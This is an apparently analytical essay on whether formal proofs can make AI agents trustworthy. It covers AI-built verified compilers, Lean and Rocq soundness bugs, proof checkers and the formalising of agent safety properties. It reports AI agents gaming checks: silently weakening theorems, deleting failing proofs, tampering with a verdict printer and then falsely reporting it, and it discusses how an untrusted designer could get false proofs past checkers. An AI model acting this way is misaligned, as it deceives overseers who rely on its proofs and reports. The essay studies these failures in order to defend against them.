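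The comparison favors the AI system, because the human experts had to invent a proof technique and Claude could copy it. Claude first tried to finish a 1,200-line partial proof that a person had abandoned, and it got stuck repeating similar attempts. It succeeded only after Paraskevopoulou told it to start again and follow the finished human proof. Paraskevopoulou wrote 114 prompts, some only to tell Claude to carry on and others to explain how to prove a difficult case. Paraskevopoulou also corrected two steps by hand and did not record the hours spent supervising.

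The theorem covers only programs that finish, so it would not apply to an agent that keeps answering requests. The human proof also covered programs that run forever, but its method fails if the compiled program takes fewer steps than the source. Claude found a case where the source takes three steps and the compiled program takes two.

Before reporting this problem, Claude had removed the condition about the number of steps from the statement it was proving, without saying so. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when the top-level theorem needed the missing condition. At another point, a file passed the check because Claude had deleted the failing proof. A receiver who supplies the final theorem has some protection against such shortcuts, because the checker compares what the designer proved with what the receiver asked for. If the designer weakens a lemma along the way, it will have to prove the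 same theorem some other way.

### Tests, certificates and proofs in the Axon compiler

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, wrote and proved correct in Lean in 34 days. About 31,000 of its 38,000 lines are theorems and proofs. The proofs for CompCert, an earlier verified compiler, took about three person-years, but CompCert compiles C. Axon's language is much simpler. It has only numbers, true-or-false values and simple arrays, and its programs can't define procedures. Rinard also thinks earlier verified compilers were almost certainly in Claude's training data.

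Axon's basic translation has a full proof. Its optimisations work by translation validation. Each one produces a certificate, which records why the optimised program behaves like the original, and a proved checker discards the optimisation if the certificate fails. Rinard also had Claude run ordinary tests, and each method caught different errors:

- A test showed that compiled programs stored values in a register that macOS reserves for itself. A proof could easily have missed this, because the machine model described the processor but not the operating system.
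- The certificate checker rejected an optimisation that treated a variable as constant throughout a loop, although the loop gave it several different values.
- A proof failed because the compiler produced no code for copying a decimal number from memory into a register.

Claude spent most of its working time searching for proofs. Proofs still lagged well behind new features, so the compiler was unverified for most of the project. Claude also tried to avoid difficult proofs by weakening the theorem, adding assumptions or leaving gaps that it argued were acceptable.

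In a second experiment, Rinard (*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 build three optimisations twice, once with certificates and once with a full proof. The times below are how long Claude spent working or interacting with Rinard.

| Optimisation | Time with certificates | Time with full proof | Lines of proof added | Rinard's prompts, certificates / full proof |
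|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove code that can never run | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 4,348 | 1 / 21 |
| Also remove assignments that nothing reads | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 8,158 | 7 / 37 |
| Replace variables with known constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 6,131 | 15 / 59 |

The full proofs took between 8 and 20 times as long. The ratio falls to about four if we include the improvements Claude had to make to the certificate checker. Even so, ten hours for a proved compiler optimisation is very little compared with earlier projects.

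The proofs also affected the programs. Claude first replaced unreachable instructions with halt instructions instead of deleting them, and its assignment remover handled only three of nine kinds of assignment. It tended to choose slow algorithms that were easier to reason about. The correctness theorem allows all of this, since an optimisation that does nothing also preserves a program's behaviour. Rinard had to ask for the missing features. On the largest benchmark, the proved version of the third optimisation still took nearly ten times as long to run as the other version, including its certificate check, though it was faster on small programs. A receiver who wants a fast design would have to ask for speed as well as a proof.

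### Proving seL4's lemmas again

Other researchers test AI provers on the thousands of lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in the seL4 proof. They hide the human proof of a lemma and ask the prover to write its own.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained small language models on about 26,000 seL4 theorems. A model suggests next steps, Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard dead ends. The better model proved 77.6% of the theorems in the tests, but those were mostly the easy ones, since their human proofs made up only 36.2% of all the proof lines. It proved around 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic solvers, proved 40.3% of the theorems without any language model.

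*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.7%) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37.1% with five attempts. The successful proofs averaged only about two steps. The rate for theorems about the C code was 28.3%.

Both groups used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, which are cheap to run. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and raised success on seL4 lemmas by up to 26 percentage points by showing the model earlier proofs that had developed in a similar way. These results are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

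*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026) reports a much stronger result. Its agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory, and all 217 lemmas about several standard Rust libraries. The human proofs of Iris are public, so the model may have seen them in training, but the agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to an unfinished Lean version of Iris.

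### Why a new system is harder

Someone who proves an existing lemma again already knows that it is true and useful, and which results come before it. The designer of a new system has to find the right lemmas first.

The corrected spending agent shows the difference. It buys something only if `cost <= limit - spent`, and the receiver wants to know that `paid`, the money actually spent, never exceeds `limit`. A proof by induction on this statement alone fails. Suppose the limit is 200, `paid` is 200 and `spent` is 0. The statement holds, but the agent would approve a purchase of 100 and bring `paid` to 300. This situation never occurs, because `paid` and `spent` are always equal, but the proof has to establish that too. The designer therefore needs a stronger invariant:

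```
paid = spent  and  spent <= limit
```

The rest of the proof is routine once somebody has written this line. A benchmark made from a finished project already contains thousands of such lines. For seL4, they took more than half of the kernel-specific proof effort.

Even choosing among existing lemmas is a large part of the work of proving a theorem. Zhang and colleagues gave their model the definitions and lemmas that each human proof had used. When they withheld these on a set of 105 theorems, the model's success rate fell from 54.3% to 22.9%.

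Agents have begun to write the intermediate statements as well. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Many Claude Code agents work on the proof in parallel, and it has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, which makes it eight times as long as the original seL4 proof. The agents write specifications for individual functions. The researchers don't fully trust most of these, but Rocq rejects the proof of the top-level theorem if two of them conflict. The researchers still have to check that the top-level theorem states what they want, but they can leave much of the search for invariants to the agents.

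### Writing the program and the proof together

In "vericoding", a person writes a formal specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof. This is the same division of work as between receiver and designer. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) gives success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the Rust programs used a similar tool called Verus. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to automatic solvers, whereas a Lean proof usually needs more detail from its author. The tasks also differed between languages, so the differences in success rates don't reflect the languages alone.

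The results depended heavily on the model. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), GPT-5 solved 38.0% of 4,006 Lean tasks from one collection, while the next-best model solved 12.7%. On another collection, GPT-5 solved 76.4% of the Dafny tasks from the formal specification alone and 68.8% when it also received an informal description, so the formal specification was apparently enough for it to work from.

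Tegmark also overstates the improvement on an easier task, verifying an existing program, when he reports that success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), 68% was the best result in the original study, while 96% counts every program that at least one of several models could verify. The best single model reached about 89%. That is still a large gain, though the task only requires the model to restore missing hints such as loop invariants.

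The vericoding scores come from models available in 2025. Since Claude Opus 4.7 has proved a compiler correct in Lean and proved every core lemma of Iris, the 27% score is probably far too low for the best models of 2026. But most benchmark tasks are small and come with a finished specification, so even a score of 100% would not show that a model can prove an entire agent correct.

### Two defects around a verified compression library

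Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a library in Lean that compresses and decompresses files in the widely used zlib format, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is:

```
for all data smaller than 1 gigabyte and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it doesn't show that the library makes files smaller. The theorem also covers only data that the library itself compressed, but a decompressor has to handle damaged and malicious files too.

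*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a Claude agent attacked the library for a weekend. The theorems and documentation were removed first, so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes. Its 16 fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

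It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two defects elsewhere. The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had proved any theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file could therefore list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the figure first.

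The second defect was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and it adds the two numbers in 64-bit arithmetic. With the largest possible n, the sum wraps around, as it did in the spending agent:

```
24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which the machine stores as 23
```

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them, which overwrote other parts of memory. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the author published the results.

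The library's theorems remained true. The first defect was in code without a specification, and the second was in the trusted computing base. Csmith similarly found CompCert's errors outside the proved passes. Fuzzing finds crashes and memory errors well but often can't detect wrong output, so the clean result for the library's code is stronger evidence of memory safety than of correct decompression. The agent needed only a weekend to find both defects, so AI systems have also made it easier for a receiver to test the parts that a proof leaves out, and for an attacker to search them.

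### Costs that remain

In some cases, writing a proof now takes days instead of months. Paraskevopoulou's whole proof stayed within the usage limits of one Claude subscription. But experts led this work. Paraskevopoulou had helped develop the technique that Claude copied, and Rinard had introduced certificate-based compilation in 1999. These experiments don't show how someone without such knowledge would fare.

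People may not check even a short specification carefully. Axon's theorem depends on about 200 lines that define the source language and 500 that define the machine, all written by Claude. Rinard scanned them and found them plausible but did not examine them rigorously. They contain at least one known inaccuracy. When the processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one instruction, it rounds only the final result, but Axon's model of the processor also rounds the product. The proof still succeeds because the definition of the source language has the same inaccuracy.

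AI systems could help to write specifications too. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that most work on AI provers concerns how to prove a given specification, and proposes generating part of the specification automatically. An AI system would use a library's code and documentation to work out all the ways other programs may legitimately call the library, and the proof would have to cover every one. This could save an honest developer much work, but it is riskier with an untrusted designer, who could write documentation that declares a dangerous call illegitimate so that the proof need not cover it.

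Maintaining proofs probably takes less work with AI, but the evidence is limited. Rinard found that almost every change to a proved optimisation required more proof, and that Claude could usually supply it within hours. By comparison, one small change to seL4 took about a person-year to verify. But Axon's development lasted only 34 days, which is too short to show how much work years of changes would take.

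Checking time may even rise, because AI systems tend to write long proofs. In one case, the system that He and colleagues built replaced a one-line human proof with 29 steps. The xv6 researchers monitor how long their proofs take to check, because slow checks delay all further work. Certificates must be checked every time the compiler runs. Axon took 103 seconds to compile its largest benchmark with optimisation and about one second without it. For the simpler optimisations, checking certificates took at least 90% of the extra time.

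Even if the designer can produce proofs with little effort, the receiver still has to check them. Axon has about four lines of proof for each line of program, and seL4 had 27. At those ratios, an agent of 3 million lines would come with 12 to 81 million lines of proof. After each update, the receiver would have to recheck the proofs about any parts that the update could affect.

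## Can a designer get a false proof accepted?

A designer whose only goal is to get its proof accepted can either prove the theorem or get around the check. It might exploit an error in the checker that lets an invalid proof pass, submit a valid proof of a slightly different theorem, or get the software around the checker to report success when no valid check took place. IronFleet's build tool accidentally reported a program as correct after the prover had crashed.

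### Why the trusted part should be small

The independent checker that Pollack recommended has to be simple enough for people to judge whether it is correct. Otherwise it would need its own correctness proof, and something would have to check that proof too.

The proof assistant Isabelle uses the LCF approach, which the computer scientist Robin Milner pioneered. In this approach, theorems are a special type of data that only a small set of functions, one for each rule of inference, can create. Users can add their own programs to help construct proofs, and Paulson notes in *Computational Logic* (2017) that this does not compromise correctness.

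A very simple checker accepts only very small steps, so its proofs are long. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes a series of eleven checkers that addresses this problem. The first, Level 1, is so simple that people can establish its soundness by reading and discussing it. Each later level accepts new kinds of steps, which shortens proofs, and comes with a proof that it is still sound.

### Soundness defects in Rocq and Lean

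Proof assistants have had soundness bugs before. The developers of Coq, now called Rocq, keep a list of critical errors in their software, and Debian's *critical-bugs.md* is a copy of it. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Several recent defects in Rocq were in its guard checker, which makes sure that recursive functions finish, because one that never finishes could prove anything. Rocq (2025) fixed one in version 9.1, released on September 15, 2025. VulnCheck's advisory *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0* credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding another, which affected every version before 9.2.0, released on March 30, 2026 (Rocq, 2026). A third was still present in 9.2.0, according to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive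 Tree After Transport*.

VulnCheck rates the last two as medium, 6.8 out of 10. That rating seems reasonable for mathematicians who check their own work. But someone who receives untrusted proofs could no longer rely on any proof an affected version had accepted.

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in Lean's kernel in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the July 22 fix. A hostile program could use this bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible.

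The other bug came to light on July 25, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians have been trying to settle it for nearly a century. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check part of a type definition. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it because of an unrelated gap.

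Lean's developers published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later, and the Lean Language Reference records its release the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's error, which was repaired a week earlier, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

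More repairs followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August 10, lists the two July bugs, three more soundness bugs and a possible fourth. Two of the five confirmed bugs also affected comparator, Lean's strictest checking tool, unless the user ran an external checker too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September 14, reports fixes for three soundness issues found by AI adversarial testing, some of which may also be on the August list.

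This doesn't mean that Lean became less reliable in 2026, because people had begun to search for its defects with much stronger AI models. But an untrusted designer can run the same search and not report what it finds.

### Making sure it is the right theorem

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For honest proofs, two blue check marks in Lean's editor are usually enough. But a Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean reads the file and changes what the rest of it means, so the receiver might see the right theorem on the screen while Lean checks a different one.

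Lean's *Comparator* explains how comparator guards against this:

1. The receiver writes a file with the theorem and all the definitions it uses, before building anything from the designer.
2. Comparator builds the designer's file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can change.
3. Another tool exports the definitions and proofs as plain data, with no code that could run.
4. Comparator checks that the theorem and all its definitions match the receiver's, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
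5. Lean's kernel checks the exported proof again. Nanoda can check it too, if the receiver switches this on.

Suppose the receiver asks for a proof that `paid` never exceeds `limit`, and the receiver's file sets `limit` to 200. The designer could set `limit` to 10,000 and prove a theorem with the same wording. Comparator would reject this proof because the definitions of `limit` differ.

The list of permitted axioms matters because Lean can settle a calculation by running compiled code and adding the answer as an axiom. This is faster than having Lean's kernel do the calculation, but the receiver has to trust the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled version sometimes disagreed with its logical definition. The security company found the error with GPT-5.6 and used the resulting contradiction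 to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel had no defect and its editor showed the blue check marks, but the list of axioms behind the theorem included an extra one. Lean's developers fixed the associated memory error within about three hours and the disagreement itself within five days.

A receiver who forbids this shortcut will also reject some honest proofs. Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a project to verify code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library, relies on the shortcut for some of its proofs.

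Comparator offers less protection if the receiver leaves a definition for the designer to fill in. Its documentation gives an example about the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The receiver asks for a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false", but the designer can submit the hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. The documentation therefore says that someone or something else must always check such answers. A request for an agent has the same problem, because the designer fills in the agent, and many agents that the receiver wouldn't want can still satisfy a theorem about spending.

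A proof can also be about the wrong problem because two programs read the same file differently. Philipp found that a solver called Sundance ignores commands that withdraw an assumption, so it can prove a contradiction that depends on a withdrawn assumption. Philipp's verified checker accepted such a proof because it was valid for the problem Sundance had passed on. The receiver's checker has to read the original problem itself, just as Necula and Lee's receiver recomputes the verification condition.

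### When several checkers agree

A second checker helps a lot against honest mistakes. If each of two unrelated checkers misses one faulty proof in a thousand, both will miss the same one only about once in a million. But a hostile designer can look for a defect in each checker and write a single proof that exploits both, as Kumar's did. If each defect takes a month to find, the designer needs about two months to find both, plus time to combine them. Requiring both checkers to accept a proof therefore makes an attack harder, but by much less than the one-in-a-million figure suggests.

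Checkers also need to be independent of each other. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean itself. It was between 20% and 50% slower than the official one, and Carneiro had proved parts of it correct. But the bug behind the Collatz disproof affected it too, because the relevant code was ported from the official checker. Even independently written checkers share Lean's logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect them all.

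Lean's developers also collect public tests for checkers. One of them, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, contains the kind of ill-formed definition that Lean's kernel accepted in July, and a correct checker must reject it. Such tests help keep known defects out of new checkers, but they don't reveal unknown ones.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will get past human experts within a year. The proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it without anyone finding the flaw for 48 hours. Max expects this to happen because AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and reinforcement learning tends to produce models that cheat.

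Thomas expects more soundness bugs and more cheating but thinks experts would notice. They can safely examine the exported proof in many ways because it contains no executable code. For example, Lean reports an error if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code.

Thomas's argument is less reassuring for someone who receives an agent, because experts will be suspicious of a disproof of a famous conjecture, but few will look at a proof that a particular agent never overspends. Thomas also worries much more about exploits hidden in very large proofs. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits, and a proof about a large agent could be longer.

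### Verified checkers with unverified tools around them

Philipp had AI agents build a checking system designed so that nobody has to trust them. It checks answers from automatic solvers, on which tools such as Verus depend. Verus turns a Rust program and its specification into queries, and accepts the program if a solver called z3 finds each query unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true. If a solver says that such values exist, anyone can test them. If it says that none exist, it has to supply a certificate, a list of steps that a checker can follow. Here is a small example, in which `x` and `y` can each be true or false:

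```
1: x or y
2: x or not y
3: not x or y
4: not x or not y
5: x                from 1 and 2
6: contradiction    from 5, 3 and 4
```

The query consists of lines 1 to 4. If `x` were false, line 1 would make `y` true and line 2 would make it false, so `x` must be true. But then line 3 makes `y` true and line 4 makes it false. Each step lists the lines it uses, so the checker doesn't have to search for this argument.

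The agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote two checkers for each certificate format, except that certificates about bit-level and floating-point arithmetic had only one. In each pair, they proved one checker sound in Isabelle and wrote a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

The system certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages, 3,710 of them with both checkers. Certification took about as long as Verus's own work on the packages. Three of the packages were the new checkers and the other 17 were Philipp's examples, so the result doesn't show how many queries from other Rust programs the system could certify.

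Philipp then planted defects to see whether the system would accept them:

| Planted defect | Number planted | Number accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty translation into a solver query | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Tampering with the printed verdict | 3 | 3 |

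The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. This is an advantage over unverified checkers, since Philipp found soundness defects in three of them, including the widely used drat-trim.

The accepted defects got through because of gaps in the unverified tools and procedures around the checkers. Philipp counted six gaps. The protection for specifications covered only some ways of changing a file. The tool that looked for unproved assumptions skipped certain files and missed assumptions with unusual formatting. Nothing rejected empty tests or required the agents to run the translation check, even though that check caught every planted error. The proofs also didn't cover the function that prints the verdict, so a modified checker could reject a certificate and still print that the certificate was verified.

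Philipp closed these gaps, and the system then stopped all the planted defects. But the repairs were meant to stop those particular defects, and two new variants had already defeated the first repair to the printed verdict. The protective tools also ran under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them.

The agents' own reports were not reliable evidence either. Philipp first asked AI agents to invent attacks, but their safety guardrails blocked or halted the attempt. Before that, one agent tampered with the function that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. During development, independent reviewers repeatedly found errors in the formal description of the translation, even though the agents' validation tool reported full success every time. Philipp warns that the reviewers may share the agents' blind spots, because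 they all use models from one family.

A certified solver answer also doesn't show that Verus translated the Rust program correctly. The version Philipp used has three known translation errors that can make Verus accept a false statement even though the solver's answers are correct.

Someone who receives a finished design can avoid some of these problems by accepting only files from the designer and checking them on a separate machine. The designer then can't edit the specification or the program that prints the verdict, but it can still write a file that the receiver's programs misread. In one of Philipp's reviews, the checker and the translation validator interpreted the same text differently, and together they certified a false result.

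## What would the theorem have to say about an agent?

Even if the receiver can reliably check that it has a valid proof of exactly the theorem it asked for, it must first choose that theorem. Some properties of an agent are easy to write in logic because they concern only what happens inside a computer. Others depend on things outside the computer, such as floors, viruses or people, which the receiver must also describe in logic.

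The table below orders six properties by how hard they are to formalise. The letter t stands for any step in the agent's run, and each statement has to hold for every input the agent might receive.

| Property | Near-formal statement | What the proof assumes about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | `address(t)` is in `allowed(t)` | the processor and memory behave like the model |
| Resource limits | `used(t) <= limit` | the meter counts everything the agent uses |
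| Isolation | if two runs differ only in the secret, outsiders observe the same in both | outsiders can observe only what the model includes |
| Action filter | if the agent does `a` at t, then `filter(a, history(t)) = accept` | the agent has no way to act that bypasses the filter |
| Physical bounds | `position(t)` is in `safe`, for every disturbance the model allows | sensors, machinery and surroundings stay within the modelled ranges |
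| Absence of harm | P(harm if the agent acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ δ | the model covers everyone the agent can affect, and the definition of harm is right |

Even a simple resource limit can depend on the hardware. If the agent must answer within a second, the proof has to convert an instruction count into a running time, and an instruction takes longer when its data isn't in the cache.

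Isolation takes more care to state, because a leak shows up only when someone compares two runs. Suppose an agent knows a customer's medical record, and orders black pens if the customer is ill and blue pens otherwise. A tester who watches only one run sees a harmless order. The formula rules this agent out because two runs that differ only in the medical record produce different orders. seL4's confidentiality theorem is based on a similar comparison, but it doesn't cover timing.

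The receiver can get the filter property without analysing the agent at all, by running it inside a short loop:

```
repeat:
    a = agent(history)
    if filter(a, history) = accept:
        do(a)
    add a and its result to history
```

The proof is about the loop, so `agent` can be anything, including a neural network. The Airlock, which requires a proof before each tool call, works similarly. The hard part is deciding what the filter should accept.

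Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Secure Formal Raising*, found a gap of this kind in a security model for the environment in which people train an AI system. In their model, evidence can be true, false, unknown or contradictory. They prove six invariants, which together force the system to admit only confirmed evidence. They also wrote the system in C and tried every case up to a fixed size. The invariants held, but the search exposed a "confused deputy" problem with tool calls, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For instance, a purchasing agent might follow an emailed instruction to pay a false invoice, and a filter that checks only whether the agent may make payments would allow it. Drechsler and Plump closed the gap by adding a requirement about where a request comes from.

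### A cart that has to stop in time

Suppose the purchasing agent also drives a cart through a warehouse. The cart's sensor detects obstacles up to 8 metres away. The cart takes half a second to react and then brakes. The receiver wants a proof that it never hits a stationary obstacle. If v is the speed and b is how strongly the cart brakes, it needs this distance to stop:

```
stopping distance = 0.5*v + v^2 / (2*b)
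```

At 4 metres per second, with b equal to 2 metres per second squared, the cart stops within 2 + 4 = 6 metres, so the designer can prove that it is safe. On a wet floor, b might be only 1. The cart then needs 2 + 8 = 10 metres and hits the obstacle, although the proof is still valid.

The receiver can instead demand a proof for every b of at least 1. This more cautious model covers more floors, but the designer then has to reduce the cart's top speed to about 3.5 metres per second. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such specifications, for example to keep a drone within a safe region.

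Nobody has a comparable formula for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many different facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The theorem could instead cover only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

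*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, as in the last row of the table. This avoids blaming the agent for harm that would have happened anyway. But if the agent's job is to order medicines for a hospital, letting them run out counts as harmless, because doing nothing would have had the same result.

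### Machines that refuse to run without a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want proofs for hardware as well as software. AI systems would first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, perhaps by training neural networks, and then rewrite these discoveries as ordinary code with a proof. Computers would contain secure chips that run only such code. Similar chips would control physical devices through "provable contracts", so that a drone couldn't take off and a DNA synthesiser couldn't start without a proof that the action meets its specification. Higher-level contracts would determine who may change the others, for instance by a vote.

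Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them.

Their examples vary greatly in difficulty. They call it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which is a filter property. But they discuss a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, and they want biochemical design systems to release only designs that are provably safe for humans. That requires a theorem about the absence of harm. They suggest solving the easier problems before trying to formalise a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct.

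### From a proof about a model to a probability

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation

They rank world models by how much safety each kind could provide. A simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications that hold in every possible world, and so need no world model, rank highest. The spending limit comes close to this top level because it holds whatever offers the agent receives. The cart's guarantee can't come close, because some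 floors are too slippery at any useful speed.

A proof about a model can still give a probability for the real world. Suppose the designer proves that the agent meets its specification for n steps as long as the model is right. Suppose also that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it goes wrong with probability at most ε. Then:

```
P(model right at step 1)           >= 1 - ε
P(model right at steps 1 and 2)    >= (1 - ε)^2
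P(model right at all n steps)      >= (1 - ε)^n
P(agent meets the specification)   >= (1 - ε)^n
```

The last line follows because the proof covers every run in which the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give this bound as a very simple example.

The bound weakens quickly over long runs. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the agent has at least a 99% chance of meeting its specification over 100 steps, 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000 steps. An agent that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year, so a 99% guarantee over a year would require ε to be below about 1 in 52 million. If the verifier shows only that a violation has probability at most δ within the model, the receiver also has to subtract δ from the bound.

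The formula gives a minimum for the probability that the agent succeeds, so a bound of 37% doesn't mean that it will probably fail. The true probability may be much higher, because many errors in a model are harmless. For example, if the cart brakes better than the model predicts, it stops sooner.

The greater difficulty is that no proof supplies ε. The receiver has to estimate it, usually from past observations, and a capable agent can make that estimate useless. Suppose the warehouse model leaves out a steep ramp on one of 10,000 routes and is right about the rest. If routes are chosen at random, the model is wrong on about one trip in 10,000. But if the route with the ramp looks like a shortcut in the model, an agent that searches for the fastest route will take it on every trip.

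Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will create new situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change. They recommend stating the model's uncertainty and checking the model against events while the agent runs. Nobody can predict people's behaviour precisely, so the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the proof has to cover all of them. This is how the cart's designer dealt with wet floors. As the set grows, the agent can prove fewer actions safe.

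### Objections about physics and data

Critics of both proposals object that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which to derive such proofs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out certain errors in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but its engineers had no proof that the landing would succeed. Self-driving cars also don't come with a proof that they will never crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

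Complete rules wouldn't be enough, because a prediction also needs data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in a footnote. Even with a perfect theory of physics, we can't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which people have to infer from observations. The amount of data could be enormous. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. It had two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

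Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks proving that a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Defenders of the proposals reply that a DNA synthesiser could come with a narrower proof, that it cannot make certain known pathogens. The theorem might look like this:

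```
for every sequence x that the machine makes and every listed pathogen p:
    difference(x, p) > k
```

This is an action filter that compares strings of letters without simulating a body, so it looks achievable. But it wouldn't stop a new virus that resembles nothing on the list, or a customer who orders harmless-looking fragments from several machines and joins them. The narrower theorem therefore addresses the objection but provides only part of what Tegmark and Omohundro wanted from their example.

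Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where people know less. This is correct, but for a new virus the guarantee might be too weak to use.

They also argue that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, the world must be predictable enough for someone to build an accurate model. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the agent might choose. And an AI system's ability to predict something doesn't give the receiver a model that people can inspect.

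Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that the assumptions are unavoidable but thinks making them explicit doesn't solve the problem, because the receiver still has to be convinced that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking how likely each case is.

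Both have a point, and which point matters more depends on the property. For the cart, a formal model adds a lot. Once people have measured the brakes and the sensor, the proof covers every combination of speed and distance, which no list of threats would do. For harm to society, nearly all the doubt concerns the model, so a proof removes little of it.

### Objections about scale and competition

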